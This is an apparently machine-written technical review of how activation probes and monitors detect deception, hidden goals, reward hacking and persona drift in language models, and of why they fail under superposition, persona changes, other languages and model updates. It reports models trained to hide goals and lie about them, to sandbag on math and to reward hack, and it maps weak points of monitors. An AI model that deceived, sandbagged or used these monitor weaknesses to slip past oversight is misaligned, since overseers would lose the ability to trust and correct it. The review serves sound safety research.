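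A probe that only detected the instructions would still have done badly, because steps before the agent began the hidden task counted as harmless. A probe also couldn't rely on the kind of action the agent took, because in most honest BashArena runs the agent read or edited security settings that some of the hidden tasks also involved. But an agent that develops a harmful goal during training won't have that goal written in its instructions, so these tests may overstate how well the probes would detect such an agent.

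The monitor also supplies both answers itself, so a high score suggests that the model represents "No" as false, given what it has done. It doesn't show that the agent was in a deceptive mode when it acted. The score is still useful for oversight, but it is weak evidence about whether sabotage has its own subspace.

False alarms remain a problem even when they occur on only 1% of harmless steps. BashArena runs with this agent averaged about 66 steps. If errors at different steps were independent, a run of that length with no hidden task would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. Errors probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower the figure, but a developer would still need a second check. The researchers also set each threshold using the test's own harmless steps, so a threshold chosen in advance might perform worse.

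### Catching a false denial

A harder test uses transcripts that contain no evidence of whether the model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked eight models, each trained to have a hidden goal and deny it, whether they had particular goals. The same denial could be a lie or the truth, depending on the model. The transformer probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last. But at a 2% false-positive rate, its median recall was only 40%.

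The probe did no better on this test than a much simpler method, which was to ask each model whether it had responded truthfully and compare the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. Both methods had a median AUROC of 0.91. But in the sabotage tests, the best probes clearly outperformed this kind of self-report.

One of the eight models had a hidden goal with only some users. The last line of its instructions identified the user as an enterprise or free-tier customer. With enterprise customers, it recommended renting computer chips from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denied having a hidden goal. With free-tier customers, its training kept it close to the original model.

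The probe detected 94% of the model's false denials of its goal to enterprise customers, at a 2% false-positive rate (AUROC 0.997). It flagged 2% of the model's denials of the same goal to free-tier customers (AUROC 0.745). Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may not believe it has the goal, in which case its denial isn't a lie.

The comparison also controls well for topic. The questions concerned the same goal in both cases, so a probe that only recognized the subject should have given similar results. But the comparison shows a weakness in using such probes to audit a model before release, because an auditor who spoke only to the free-tier persona would find almost nothing wrong.

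The probe's AUROC was 0.63 on the model that deliberately did badly on math questions in English, and it rose to 0.93 when the researchers put an example of this behavior earlier in the conversation. They take this as a sign that the model may not have believed it had the goal until it saw the example. But the example also adds evidence against the model's denial to the transcript, and the probe was trained on transcripts with such evidence, so the improvement doesn't establish what the model believed before.

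Seven of the eight models came from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study with much less encouraging results. The researchers trained 13 models to act on a hidden belief and deny holding it. One model assumed its user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but claimed not to know the user's gender. The researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

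They tested four lie detectors on these models and on models that had only been told to lie. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers left unflagged. Guessing would score 0.5.

| | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Early deception probe, trained on instructed pretending | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
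| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning.

The detectors failed for different reasons. When the researchers gave models the gender secret through a prompt instead of training, the early probe still did poorly, so it seems unable to handle this type of lie at all. The "did you lie?" probe worked well in that setting, so the training probably caused its decline. Thresholds also contributed to the failures. On the trained lies, the early probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often (AUROC 0.75), but a threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer separated them. Cooney and colleagues also found a mistake in how the early probe's threshold was originally set. Correcting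 it cut recall at a 1% false-positive rate from at least 96% to 73%.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their transformer probe directly with the "did you lie?" probe on the seven kinds of model that both groups tested. The transformer probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 against honest answers to control questions, compared with 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe. Single-layer linear probes trained on the same new data as the transformer probe scored between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer, so the larger probe accounts for between about half of the gap and all of it. But in this comparison the transformer probe could draw on the model's written reasoning, which stated the hidden goal, so the 0.94 doesn't show how well the probe would do on a model whose reasoning doesn't reveal its goal.

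The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Better probes can extract more information from the activations, but neither study supports relying on a probe alone to rule out a hidden goal.

### Reward hacking and shifts in personality

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of success while defeating its purpose, for example by padding an answer with phrases that a grader favors. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on examples of reward hacking and made control versions with ordinary instruction data. They used sparse autoencoders to turn the activations into features, trained a linear classifier to tell the two versions apart, and averaged its scores over tokens and layers.

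The scores generally rose with the share of reward hacking in the fine-tuning data, including for mixtures the classifier had not seen. On models trained with some reward hacking, the monitor's decisions matched GPT-4o's judgments of the answers with an F1 score of 0.76 to 0.96. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.

The labels, however, record how each model was trained, not whether a particular response was a hack. The classifier may detect a side effect of the fine-tuning that also appears in harmless answers. A high F1 doesn't rule this out, because if 80% of a model's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.89. A stronger test would measure how well the monitor separates hacks from honest answers by the same model to similar prompts.

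When the models reasoned step by step, the signal was also strongest at different times, early in Llama and late in Qwen. A monitor that read only the first few hundred tokens could therefore work on one model and miss most of the signal in another.

Topic is a more obvious problem for monitors of personality. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* describes 2,940 simulated conversations between Gemma-2-27B and users with contrasting styles, such as ironic and diplomatic. The model took on the user's style without being told to, and its activations shifted by an average of 3.4 to 6.4 standard deviations along components built from personality traits.

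With neutral users, the topic category alone explained 53% to 64% of the variance along these components. For example, creative writing and politics lay at opposite ends of the agreeableness component. The text of the replies changed as well, so the components seem to track the model's manner. But a monitor that used one threshold for every conversation would mostly detect the topic. It would work better if it compared each conversation with others on the same topic. The same is true of a monitor for drift along the Assistant Axis.

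### Checking a model while it trains

A developer can also apply a monitor between training steps, to learn whether fine-tuning is changing the model's character. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), Nghiem, Ho and colleagues extracted seven directions from each of four models before fine-tuning: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. Every 10 training steps, they ran the model on the same 115 neutral prompts and averaged its activations at the last prompt token. For each trait direction d, they measured

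drift = (average activation now − average activation before fine-tuning) · d

A separate predictor for each model then used the seven drift values to estimate how often the model would give misaligned answers, and flagged the model if the estimate exceeded 6%. On 468 checkpoints from three datasets not used to set up the monitors, the predictors missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous.

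The choice of directions affected the error rates. The same test missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humor and formality, and 43.9% when it used random directions. A single direction for an evil persona missed only 3.7% but flagged 25.5% of the safe checkpoints.

In another experiment, the researchers controlled for topic by fine-tuning models on questions about extreme sports, paired with either dangerous or harmless advice. In Llama and Qwen, the harmless advice moved the activations 72% and 65% as far as the dangerous advice did, so a monitor that measured only the amount of change could easily have confused them. The seven-number profile missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones. Among the monitors described here, this one has some of the best evidence that it detects a change in behavior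 rather than a change in topic.

The monitor gives little advance warning, however. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behavioral test did in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Its main benefit is that a developer can run the full behavioral test only when the monitor raises an alarm. Setting up the monitor requires labeled training runs, including some that produce misaligned models. When Nghiem and colleagues applied their main predictor to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without such runs, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. After they calibrated it on that model, it missed 16.4% of them.

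## How does superposition limit what a monitor can read?

An activation holds every feature the model represents at that token, from the language and subject of the text to the model's behavioral modes. If a model had no more features than dimensions, each feature could have a direction at right angles to all the others, and a probe could read one without picking up the rest. Most researchers believe that language models have many more features than dimensions. If so, the feature directions must overlap, which is called superposition, and a probe for deception will also pick up a little of whatever else is active.

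### Why a network would share dimensions

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues used toy models to show how superposition can arise, work that Shi and colleagues review in their survey. Each small network had to compress a list of feature values into a shorter list of numbers, then reconstruct the original. The network gave some features their own dimension, made others share, and dropped the rest, depending on how important and how rare the features were. When the features were sparse (each usually zero), the network stored more features than it had dimensions.

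In the smallest case of superposition, a network stores two features, f₁ and f₂, in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. It recovers f₁ from positive values of h and f₂ from negative ones. This works unless both features are active, when they cancel out and the network detects neither. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on one input in 10,000. A network that stored only one of the features would be wrong about the other on one input in 100. Sharing a number therefore causes fewer errors when features are rare, but the errors are concentrated on unusual combinations of features.

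Features interfere even less when they share a large activation space. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Even among a million random directions, the closest to a given direction would have a cosine of only about 0.08 with it.

### What the probe picks up

Suppose a probe reads along w, the direction of its target feature. If the target has strength f and every other feature j has strength fⱼ and direction wⱼ, all directions having length 1, the reading is

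w · h = f + Σⱼ fⱼ (w · wⱼ)

The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, calculates the size of the interference when the directions are random. Each dot product w · wⱼ averages zero and has a variance of 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. If k other features are active at strength 1, their variances add to k/d, so the interference has a standard deviation of √(k/d). With 4,096 dimensions and 100 other active features, this is 10/64, or about 0.16.

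The interference roughly follows a bell curve, which gives the error rates for a strong target and a faint one.

| Strength of the target | Threshold | False alarms | Recall if the threshold allows 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.07% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 17% | 34% |

A monitor can easily read a strongly expressed mode despite this much interference, but it cannot easily read a faint one. The probe for the faint mode would still have an AUROC of 0.91, which could look good in a paper.

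The calculation assumes the interfering features are equally strong. In general, the variance of the interference is the sum of their squared strengths divided by d, so one feature at strength 10 interferes as much as 100 features at strength 1. This may matter in practice, because Vompa found that a few features in Qwen3-4B were far stronger than the rest. Amplifying the whole activation doesn't help, since it amplifies the signal and the interference equally.

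Averaging over tokens can help a great deal if a different set of features interferes at each token. In that case, averaging over 25 tokens would cut the standard deviation to 0.03 and the false alarms for the faint mode to fewer than one in a million. But the tokens of a response usually share a subject, language and style, so much of the interference repeats across tokens and averaging doesn't remove it.

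### Interference that doesn't average out

Suppose the feature for computer security has a direction with a cosine of 0.3 to the probe's. Whenever this feature is active at strength 1, it adds 0.3 to the reading. In conversations about security, the false alarm rate rises from 0.07% to 10% for the strong mode and from 17% to 83% for the faint mode. Averaging over tokens now increases false alarms for the faint mode. It removes the random part of the interference but leaves the 0.3, which is twice the threshold, so the monitor flags nearly every harmless response about security.

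Features cause trouble for a monitor when they are active in some conversations and not in others. A feature that was active at the same strength in all text would cause no trouble, because a developer who sets the monitor's threshold on harmless traffic would already have allowed for it.

Interference thus depends on more than the overlap between directions, as Costa and Tolooshams (2026) argue in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*. Their measure multiplies the overlap between two features by how often both are active and by the average product of their strengths when they are. They point out that frequent weak interactions and rare strong ones can have the same average. The two would affect a monitor very differently. With a cosine of 0.3, a feature that is always active at strength 0.1 adds a constant 0.03 to the monitor's score, and the threshold can be set to account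 for that. A feature that is active at strength 2 in 5% of responses also adds 0.03 on average, but it adds 0.6 to the score of each of those responses and pushes most of them over a threshold of 0.5.

However, their measure is a poor guide to false alarms. They designed it to describe how features combine when a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation, so it is zero for two features that are never active together. Such a pair can still cause a false alarm, which happens when the overlapping feature is active and the target is absent.

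A developer who identifies the source of this kind of bias can remove it with little loss of signal. A probe direction at right angles to the security feature still picks up √(1 − 0.3²), or 95%, of the target's strength. Training will tend to find such a direction if the data include harmless conversations about security, which is probably one reason such examples helped the Gemini probes. But a direction in 4,096 dimensions can be at right angles to at most 4,095 independent others. If the model has a million features, the probe can cancel the ones that interfere most, but some interference from the rest will remain.

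### Accidental and meaningful overlap

A cosine of 0.3 is about 19 times the typical value for random directions, so it would almost never arise by chance. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons a model's features might overlap. In incidental interference, unrelated features such as marine biology and abstract algebra rarely occur in the same text, so the model can reuse the same dimensions for both. In structural interference, the features share dimensions because they are related.

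One illustration of structural interference puts five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to that plane. The features overlap within each game but not between games. A method that returned five separate directions would miss this arrangement, which reflects how the games work.

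Many behavioral modes seem to overlap because they are related. The directions for different kinds of refusal typically have cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. The size of the overlap alone doesn't prove that the modes are related, because training could also push unrelated features close together if they never occurred in the same text. But it would be a strange coincidence if that had happened to so many kinds of refusal.

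The distinction affects what a developer can expect from larger models. If directions are packed roughly at random, quadrupling the number of dimensions halves the interference, provided the number of active features stays the same. But extra dimensions may not reduce structural overlap. If a model represents lying and playing a liar similarly because it treats them as similar, a wider model may also represent them similarly, and a deception probe would still have to rely on whatever differs between them.

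### How many dimensions does a linear readout need?

Vompa also derives how many dimensions are enough to read every feature at once. Suppose a model has m features with random directions, k of them are active, and there is no other noise. All m readings will be within ε of the true values, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

d ≥ (2k / ε²) × ln(2m / δ)

For a million features with 100 active at once, an error of at most 0.5 and a 99% chance of success, the requirement is about 15,300 dimensions. Because the requirement grows as k log m, where k is the number of active features and m is the total number of features, doubling k doubles it, while doubling m adds only about 550 dimensions.

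A monitor has an easier task because it needs to read only one feature, so the same reasoning gives an estimate of only about 4,200 dimensions. Even this estimate is cautious, since the bell-curve calculation for 4,096 dimensions gives about a 0.14% chance of an error above 0.5, rather than 1%. So on typical inputs, superposition of this kind wouldn't stop a monitor from reading one strongly expressed mode.

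Vompa's guarantee applies to a set of active features chosen without regard to the directions. A guarantee that covers every possible set of k active features at once requires many more dimensions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng showed in 2026 that the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as k², so doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples it.

Worst-case interference is far larger than typical interference. Out of a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the 100 most aligned with the probe's direction have an average cosine of about 0.06 with it. If exactly those features were active, they would add about 6 to the reading, or 40 times the typical interference. The 100 features pointing most strongly the other way would subtract about 6, completely hiding a mode of strength 1.

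An attacker can't activate features at will, and there may be no text that activates the required set. But some evidence from small networks suggests that attacks can exploit overlap. Shi and colleagues report that the 2022 toy models' vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen input changes more than tripled as superposition formed. In a later synthetic experiment, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed when the network had a dimension for every class it had to recognize. Neither experiment involved a monitor or a language model.

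### Represented but not accessible

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that researchers often confuse linear representation with linear accessibility. A concept is linearly represented if the activation is a weighted sum that includes the concept's direction, and linearly accessible if a linear probe can recover it. Under superposition, a concept can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible.

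Suppose a model stores two concepts, A and B, in one number, h = A + 2B, where A and B are each 0 or 1.

| | A absent | A present |
|---|---|---|
| B absent | 0 | 1 |
| B present | 2 | 3 |

Every combination has its own value, so no information is lost. But A is present at 1 and 3 and absent at 0 and 2, so no single threshold can detect it. Suppose that B never appears without A in the training data. A probe with a threshold of 0.5 will then detect A perfectly in training and on new examples of the same kind. When B appears alone, h is 2 and the probe wrongly detects A.

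Barin-Pacela and colleagues studied this problem on synthetic data with known concepts. They built activations by adding up a few active concepts in a space with fewer dimensions than concepts, then trained classifiers to detect whether one concept had a value above 0.5. They tested the classifiers on combinations of concepts that were left out of the training data.

Linear probes classified about 83% of the new combinations correctly in tests with up to 500 concepts. A form of sparse coding did better. It searches separately for each activation to find a small set of concepts that would add up to it, and it reached about 97% when given the true directions, even with 10,000 concepts. The activations therefore still contained the information, but in a form the linear probes couldn't use.

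A shortcut in the training data could also make a probe fail on new combinations, even without superposition. But a shortcut can't fully explain the failure here, because the same kind of classifier, trained on the same combinations, did well once sparse coding had separated the concepts.

### Why sparse methods don't yet solve the problem

In a real model, nobody knows the true directions, so a sparse method has to learn a dictionary of them. A sparse autoencoder also learns an encoder, which estimates in one quick step which directions are active. When the autoencoder fails, either the dictionary or the encoder could be the cause.

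To find out which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the autoencoders' dictionaries but replaced their encoders with the slower search. Performance barely improved, because many of the learned directions were wrong. An older method, which alternates between searching and updating the dictionary, got 92% of the new combinations right with up to 500 concepts. But with 5,000 concepts, its learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. So learning the dictionary was the main obstacle for both methods.

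More data helped only the older method. In a test with 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, the correlation between the concept values it recovered and the true values rose from about 0.5 with little data to about 0.98 with 1,000 examples. The autoencoders did not catch up, however much data they had.

The researchers also estimate what these limits imply for a model with a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. Sparse coding would need about 920 dimensions and a linear readout about 20,000. A typical model has 4,096, which is enough for sparse coding but too few for a linear readout. These estimates are very rough because they come from growth rates with the constant factors left out, so either could be wrong by a large multiple. The linear figure is also for the worst case, and Shi and colleagues note that its proof requires the number of active concepts to grow no faster than the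 logarithm of the total. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, far below the 100 active concepts assumed here.

The advantage of sparse coding nearly disappears on real language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared methods on eight text-classification tasks, such as identifying the subject of a news story, using activations from Gemma-2-2B. The older dictionary method averaged 95.8%, linear probes 95.6% and sparse autoencoders 94.6%. But these tasks don't test new combinations, and the researchers know of no public natural-text benchmark that does. So their explanation of why probes fail is well supported on synthetic data but largely untested on real models.

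For now, a developer who knows what to look for has little reason to replace a linear probe with a sparse autoencoder. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison on 500 named concepts in two Gemma models, where supervised directions, including linear probes, detected the concepts better than autoencoder features. Another study found that probes on autoencoder features did worse on average than ordinary probes when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled, and when the test data differed from the training data. Autoencoders may still help by suggesting concepts that nobody had thought to monitor.

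### Superposition or shared computation?

Superposition, in which features share space, explains different failures from entanglement, in which behaviors share computation. Behaviors can be entangled even when their directions are at right angles.

| Failure | Could overlapping directions explain it? | Could shared computation explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| A faint mode is lost among many active features | Yes | Not needed |
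| A monitor flags harmless text on a dangerous subject | Yes, if the subject's direction overlaps the probe's | Possibly, if the model processes both kinds of text alike |
| A probe fails on a new combination of familiar features | Yes, but so could a shortcut in the training data | Not needed |
| Steering changes a second behavior whose direction is at right angles | No | Yes |
| Steering affects behavior B through A, but not A through B | Not alone, because overlap is the same in both directions | Yes |

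When a deception probe failed on new kinds of lies, a linear probe trained on those lies usually worked. Where it did, deception was therefore linearly accessible, and the original probe was using the wrong direction.

A retrained probe might succeed only because its new dataset contains few combinations of features, and then fail again on other data. Ying and colleagues' joint probe is stronger evidence, since it is a single linear probe that worked on all the kinds of truth and lying they tested. Most of the known failures of deception probes therefore seem to come from unrepresentative training data, not from a lack of room in the activations. Superposition may make such data more harmful, because a probe can respond to more features that overlap with its target.

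If a nonlinear probe works where no linear probe does, that is a reason to suspect superposition. Hollinsworth and colleagues' transformer probe outperformed linear probes trained on the same data. But it also combined information across tokens and layers, so its advantage doesn't show that overlapping features limited the linear probes.

Direct evidence of superposition in language models is limited. Shi and colleagues found no study that listed the features in a layer of a trained network and showed that more of them could be read than the layer had dimensions. In one of the closest results, Gurnee and colleagues found in 2023 that single neurons in early layers responded to several unrelated word combinations, and that adding up the activations of three such neurons picked out one compound word almost perfectly. This is what superposition would look like, but they didn't count the features.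 Vompa calls the connection between the theory and real language models speculative.

Some evidence suggests that overlap between features affects behavior. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Minegishi and colleagues studied emergent misalignment by fine-tuning Gemma-2 2B on a mixture of secure and insecure code. Removing the half of the examples whose features lay closest to toxic features cut the number of misaligned answers from 87 to 57, a larger drop than from removing half at random. This concerns what a model learns rather than what a monitor can read. To tie a monitor's errors to superposition, researchers would need to show that the errors become more common as more features are active, roughly as √(k/d) predicts, even when the subject of the text stays the same.

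## Does a monitor stay accurate when the persona, the conversation or the model changes?

A developer usually trains a probe and sets its threshold on short prompts, using one version of a model in its default persona. In deployment, the subject of the text can change, and the model also plays other characters, holds long conversations in many languages and is eventually replaced by a new version.

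A developer can fix the probe by setting a new threshold if such a change raises every score by the same amount, because the probe still ranks cases correctly. But if some scores rise and others fall, harmful cases can end up below harmless ones, and no threshold will separate them.

### A one-sentence persona

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told eight open models to respond as an American liberal Democrat or an American conservative Republican. They measured how this changed 33 axes, such as good–bad, soft–hard and liberal–conservative. Each axis was the average difference in activation between the two words in ten pairs of opposites.

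In Llama 3.1 8B without a persona, the liberal–conservative axis was almost at right angles to the good–bad axis. The cosine between them was 0.39 under the liberal persona, so "liberal" pointed partly toward "good", and −0.47 under the conservative persona, so "liberal" pointed partly toward "bad". Other axes also changed; for example, "hard" aligned with "good" under the conservative persona but not under the liberal one.

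The eight models changed in similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.84 between pairs of models. The changes also resembled the differences between word vectors that the researchers trained separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails.

A persona can't have this effect by adding one vector p to every activation. An axis is built from differences between activations, so p would cancel out:

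(x + p) − (y + p) = x − y

A persona vector may therefore describe how a character differs from the Assistant on average, but it leaves out how the character relates other concepts to one another. These relations also affect steering. When Kozlowski and colleagues steered along one axis and measured the side effects on another, the cosine between the two axes predicted the side effects better when it was computed from the active persona than from the opposite one.

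The researchers then tested three kinds of monitor for truth and for morality: linear probes, classifiers that use sparse autoencoder features, and classifiers built from hand-picked words such as "true" and "false". They trained the monitors on uncontroversial statements without a persona, then kept them fixed. On new uncontroversial statements, the truth monitors for Llama 3.1 8B were 94% to 99% accurate and the morality monitors about 99%. Accuracy stayed high under both personas, except that one truth monitor's accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

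The monitors' outputs on disputed statements depended much more on the persona. For factual claims that liberals typically endorse, the linear probe gave a median probability of truth of 86% without a persona and 98% under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, the median was well below 50% for all three monitors. For moral stances that conservatives typically endorse, on subjects such as abortion and gun ownership, the monitors' median probabilities that a stance was acceptable ranged from 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% under the conservative one.

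Switching personas raised the scores of one side's statements and lowered the other's, and a new threshold can't correct shifts in opposite directions. Other models showed exceptions to this pattern. In Gemma 3 4B, the linear truth probe's scores for conservative claims moved the opposite way from what the researchers expected.

### Is the monitor wrong, or is it reading the character's view?

The truth monitors may have failed. Whether massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election doesn't depend on the persona, so a truth monitor should give the same output under every persona. Alternatively, the activations may represent the view the model is simulating, and the monitors may be detecting that view correctly.

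The model's answers fit the second reading. Even when given the conservative persona, Llama rarely took some positions, such as denying climate change, and the monitors likewise rated many conservative factual claims as untrue under that persona. The moral stances also have no agreed correct answers to judge the monitors against.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found something similar for preferences. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, calculated from its choices how much it favored each task, and trained a probe to predict this from the activations. In the default persona, the probe scored responses to 500 harmful tasks an average of 4.52 points lower than responses to harmless tasks on the same topics, but under an evil persona it scored them 1.15 points higher.

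A classifier that used a separate text model to process the same conversations still scored the harmful responses lower, so the persona prompt's wording alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. The probe's direction seems to represent what the current character favors. But the probe's predictions correlated at only 0.24 with the evil persona's own preferences, capturing about 6% of the variation. That is better than assuming the persona shares the Assistant's preferences, which correlated at −0.15 with its own, but the probe would still make a poor monitor.

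But playing a character doesn't always change a truth probe's readings. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. For each character, they wrote false statements the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light waves, and false statements on similar topics the character would have rejected. They scaled the probe's readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

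Prompting the model to play a character changed what it said but had little effect on these readings. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers raised the readings for statements the character would have believed by only 0.05, and a more intensive character-training method raised them by 0.12. Emergent misalignment raised the readings for false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28.

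The probe's readings didn't simply follow how firmly the model held to a claim. When challenged, the model stood by 62% of false claims after the intensive character training and 56% after the training that caused emergent misalignment, but the probe's readings had moved more than twice as far in the second case.

The results for political and historical characters may differ because the political claims are more disputed. A large model's training text contains strong evidence that there is no aether, but many confident statements on both sides of a political dispute. The political personas also left plain facts mostly intact. The results may also depend on which token the probes read. Sturgeon and colleagues used the last token of the statement, while Kozlowski and colleagues used the last token of the whole prompt, just before the model answers, where persona effects were largest. The probes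 in the Kozlowski study may therefore have picked up part of the model's upcoming answer.

Whether a monitor's reading should change with the character's beliefs depends on the monitor's purpose. A monitor for false medical advice needs a fixed standard of truth, so such a change would be an error. For a lie detector, the change could be correct, because a character who sincerely holds a false belief isn't lying. But the detector would then miss a harmful falsehood whenever the model played someone who believed it. It could also miss a goal that the model has only in another persona, as happened with the model whose hidden goal appeared only with enterprise customers.

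### Shifts during a conversation

A model can also take on a character gradually, without any instruction to play one. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B as conversations progressed. They gave the model yes/no questions with an answer already filled in and trained a probe at the answer token to tell true answers from false ones. They then computed

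margin = sum over questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

The margin is positive if the probe generally scores true answers higher, and negative if it scores false answers higher.

In Lampinen and colleagues' simplest test, the user told the model that it was "opposite day", and the conversation included two example questions with reversed answers. The margin became negative even for basic science questions. As in Jayabahu's experiment with allies and rivals, the probe had probably learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give rather than the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe had to use a direction that worked in both settings.

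The new probe still reversed in longer conversations, including one about whether the model is conscious and another in which the model talked about the power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. In both, the probe still ranked answers to basic questions correctly but came to rank answers about the conversation's subject backwards. In a scripted debate between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth as the models took turns.

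The researchers replayed the consciousness and chakra conversations as though Gemma had written them, although it had not. The effect was similar when they held a new conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself. But the readings changed much less after the model wrote a science-fiction story on request, even one about a language model becoming conscious. The model's own side of the conversation therefore has to assert the false or strange claims; their presence in the context is not enough to change the readings as much. This supports the idea that the readings follow the role the model is playing.

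The evidence comes from a few conversations. Questions about a model's consciousness have no settled answers, so the chakra conversation is the better test of factuality. The researchers read the activations after the answer, so they couldn't easily check whether this direction influences what the model says. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter model, so tests on small models may underestimate it.

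A developer could easily miss this problem, because an obvious way to check a truth probe during a long conversation is to insert some plain facts and see whether the probe still classifies them correctly. In both the political and the conversational experiments, the probe would pass that check even though its classifications of the claims under discussion changed.

### The same persona in other languages

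Researchers usually extract directions from English text. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the Assistant Axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B. The cosine between the English axis and each of the others averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. It tended to be lower for languages with less text on the web, but it was only 0.62 for Chinese, which has abundant text.

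Sampling error explains little of this. Two independent estimates of the English axis had a cosine of 0.969, and two of the Swahili axis had a cosine of 0.886. If random errors cause the disagreement within each language, an estimate of the cosine without those errors is

0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.41

The two axes would still be about 66 degrees apart. Nobody checked the machine-translated role descriptions by hand, so subtle translation changes could account for some of the angle.

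The English threshold didn't transfer to other languages either. Yoo and colleagues compared ordinary Assistant responses in each language with the English threshold for activation capping, which raises any activation that falls too low along the axis. The average English response was above the threshold, but the average response in each of the other 30 languages was below it. A monitor that used this threshold to detect drift would flag typical responses in all 30 of those languages.

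This doesn't show that the model is less like the Assistant in those languages, because writing in Swahili, for example, may shift every activation along the English axis, whichever character the model is playing. Setting a threshold for each language would correct for that. But the gap between the default Assistant and the other roles was also smaller in languages with less text, which a shift common to all characters can't explain. In those languages, a monitor may distinguish the Assistant from other roles less reliably even with an adjusted threshold.

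### A new model and an old threshold

Developers also replace the model itself. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied 16 public updates to open models, such as from a base model to its chat version. They trained linear probes on the old model to detect harmful prompts, set a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless ones, and applied the probes and threshold unchanged to the new model. They tested two of the updates on two datasets and the rest on one, for a total of 18 comparisons.

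In the worst case, the update from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC fell by 0.0058, its largest change in any comparison, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have concluded that all the probes still worked.

The monitor in the earlier example of modes A and B has almost the same numbers. Its harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves whose averages are two standard deviations apart. If the harmless scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33. Suppose an update raises every score by 1.3.

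| | Example, before | Example, after | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1% | 15% | 1.01% | 15.12% |
| Recall | 37% | 83% | 39.6% | 79.1% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.917 | 0.911 |

Adding 1.3 to every score doesn't change the ranking, so the AUROC stays the same. But the threshold stays at 2.33, so the many harmless prompts that used to score between 1.03 and 2.33 now exceed it. Harmful prompts that scored in that range now exceed it too, which raises recall.

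A model update can also lower a monitor's scores. When Mistral-7B's chat model went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its previous value, and recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. This failure is harder to notice in use because a monitor that misses more attacks raises fewer alarms.

An update can change the spread of the scores as well as their average. In the example, increasing the standard deviation by 30% without moving the average would raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 3.7%. Shire and Kim modeled both effects as

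new score = new average + (old score − old average) × (new spread / old spread)

where the averages and spreads are those of the harmless prompts. This accounted for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 tests, compared with 73.0% for a shift in the average alone. It explains the change after the fact, since it uses scores from the updated model.

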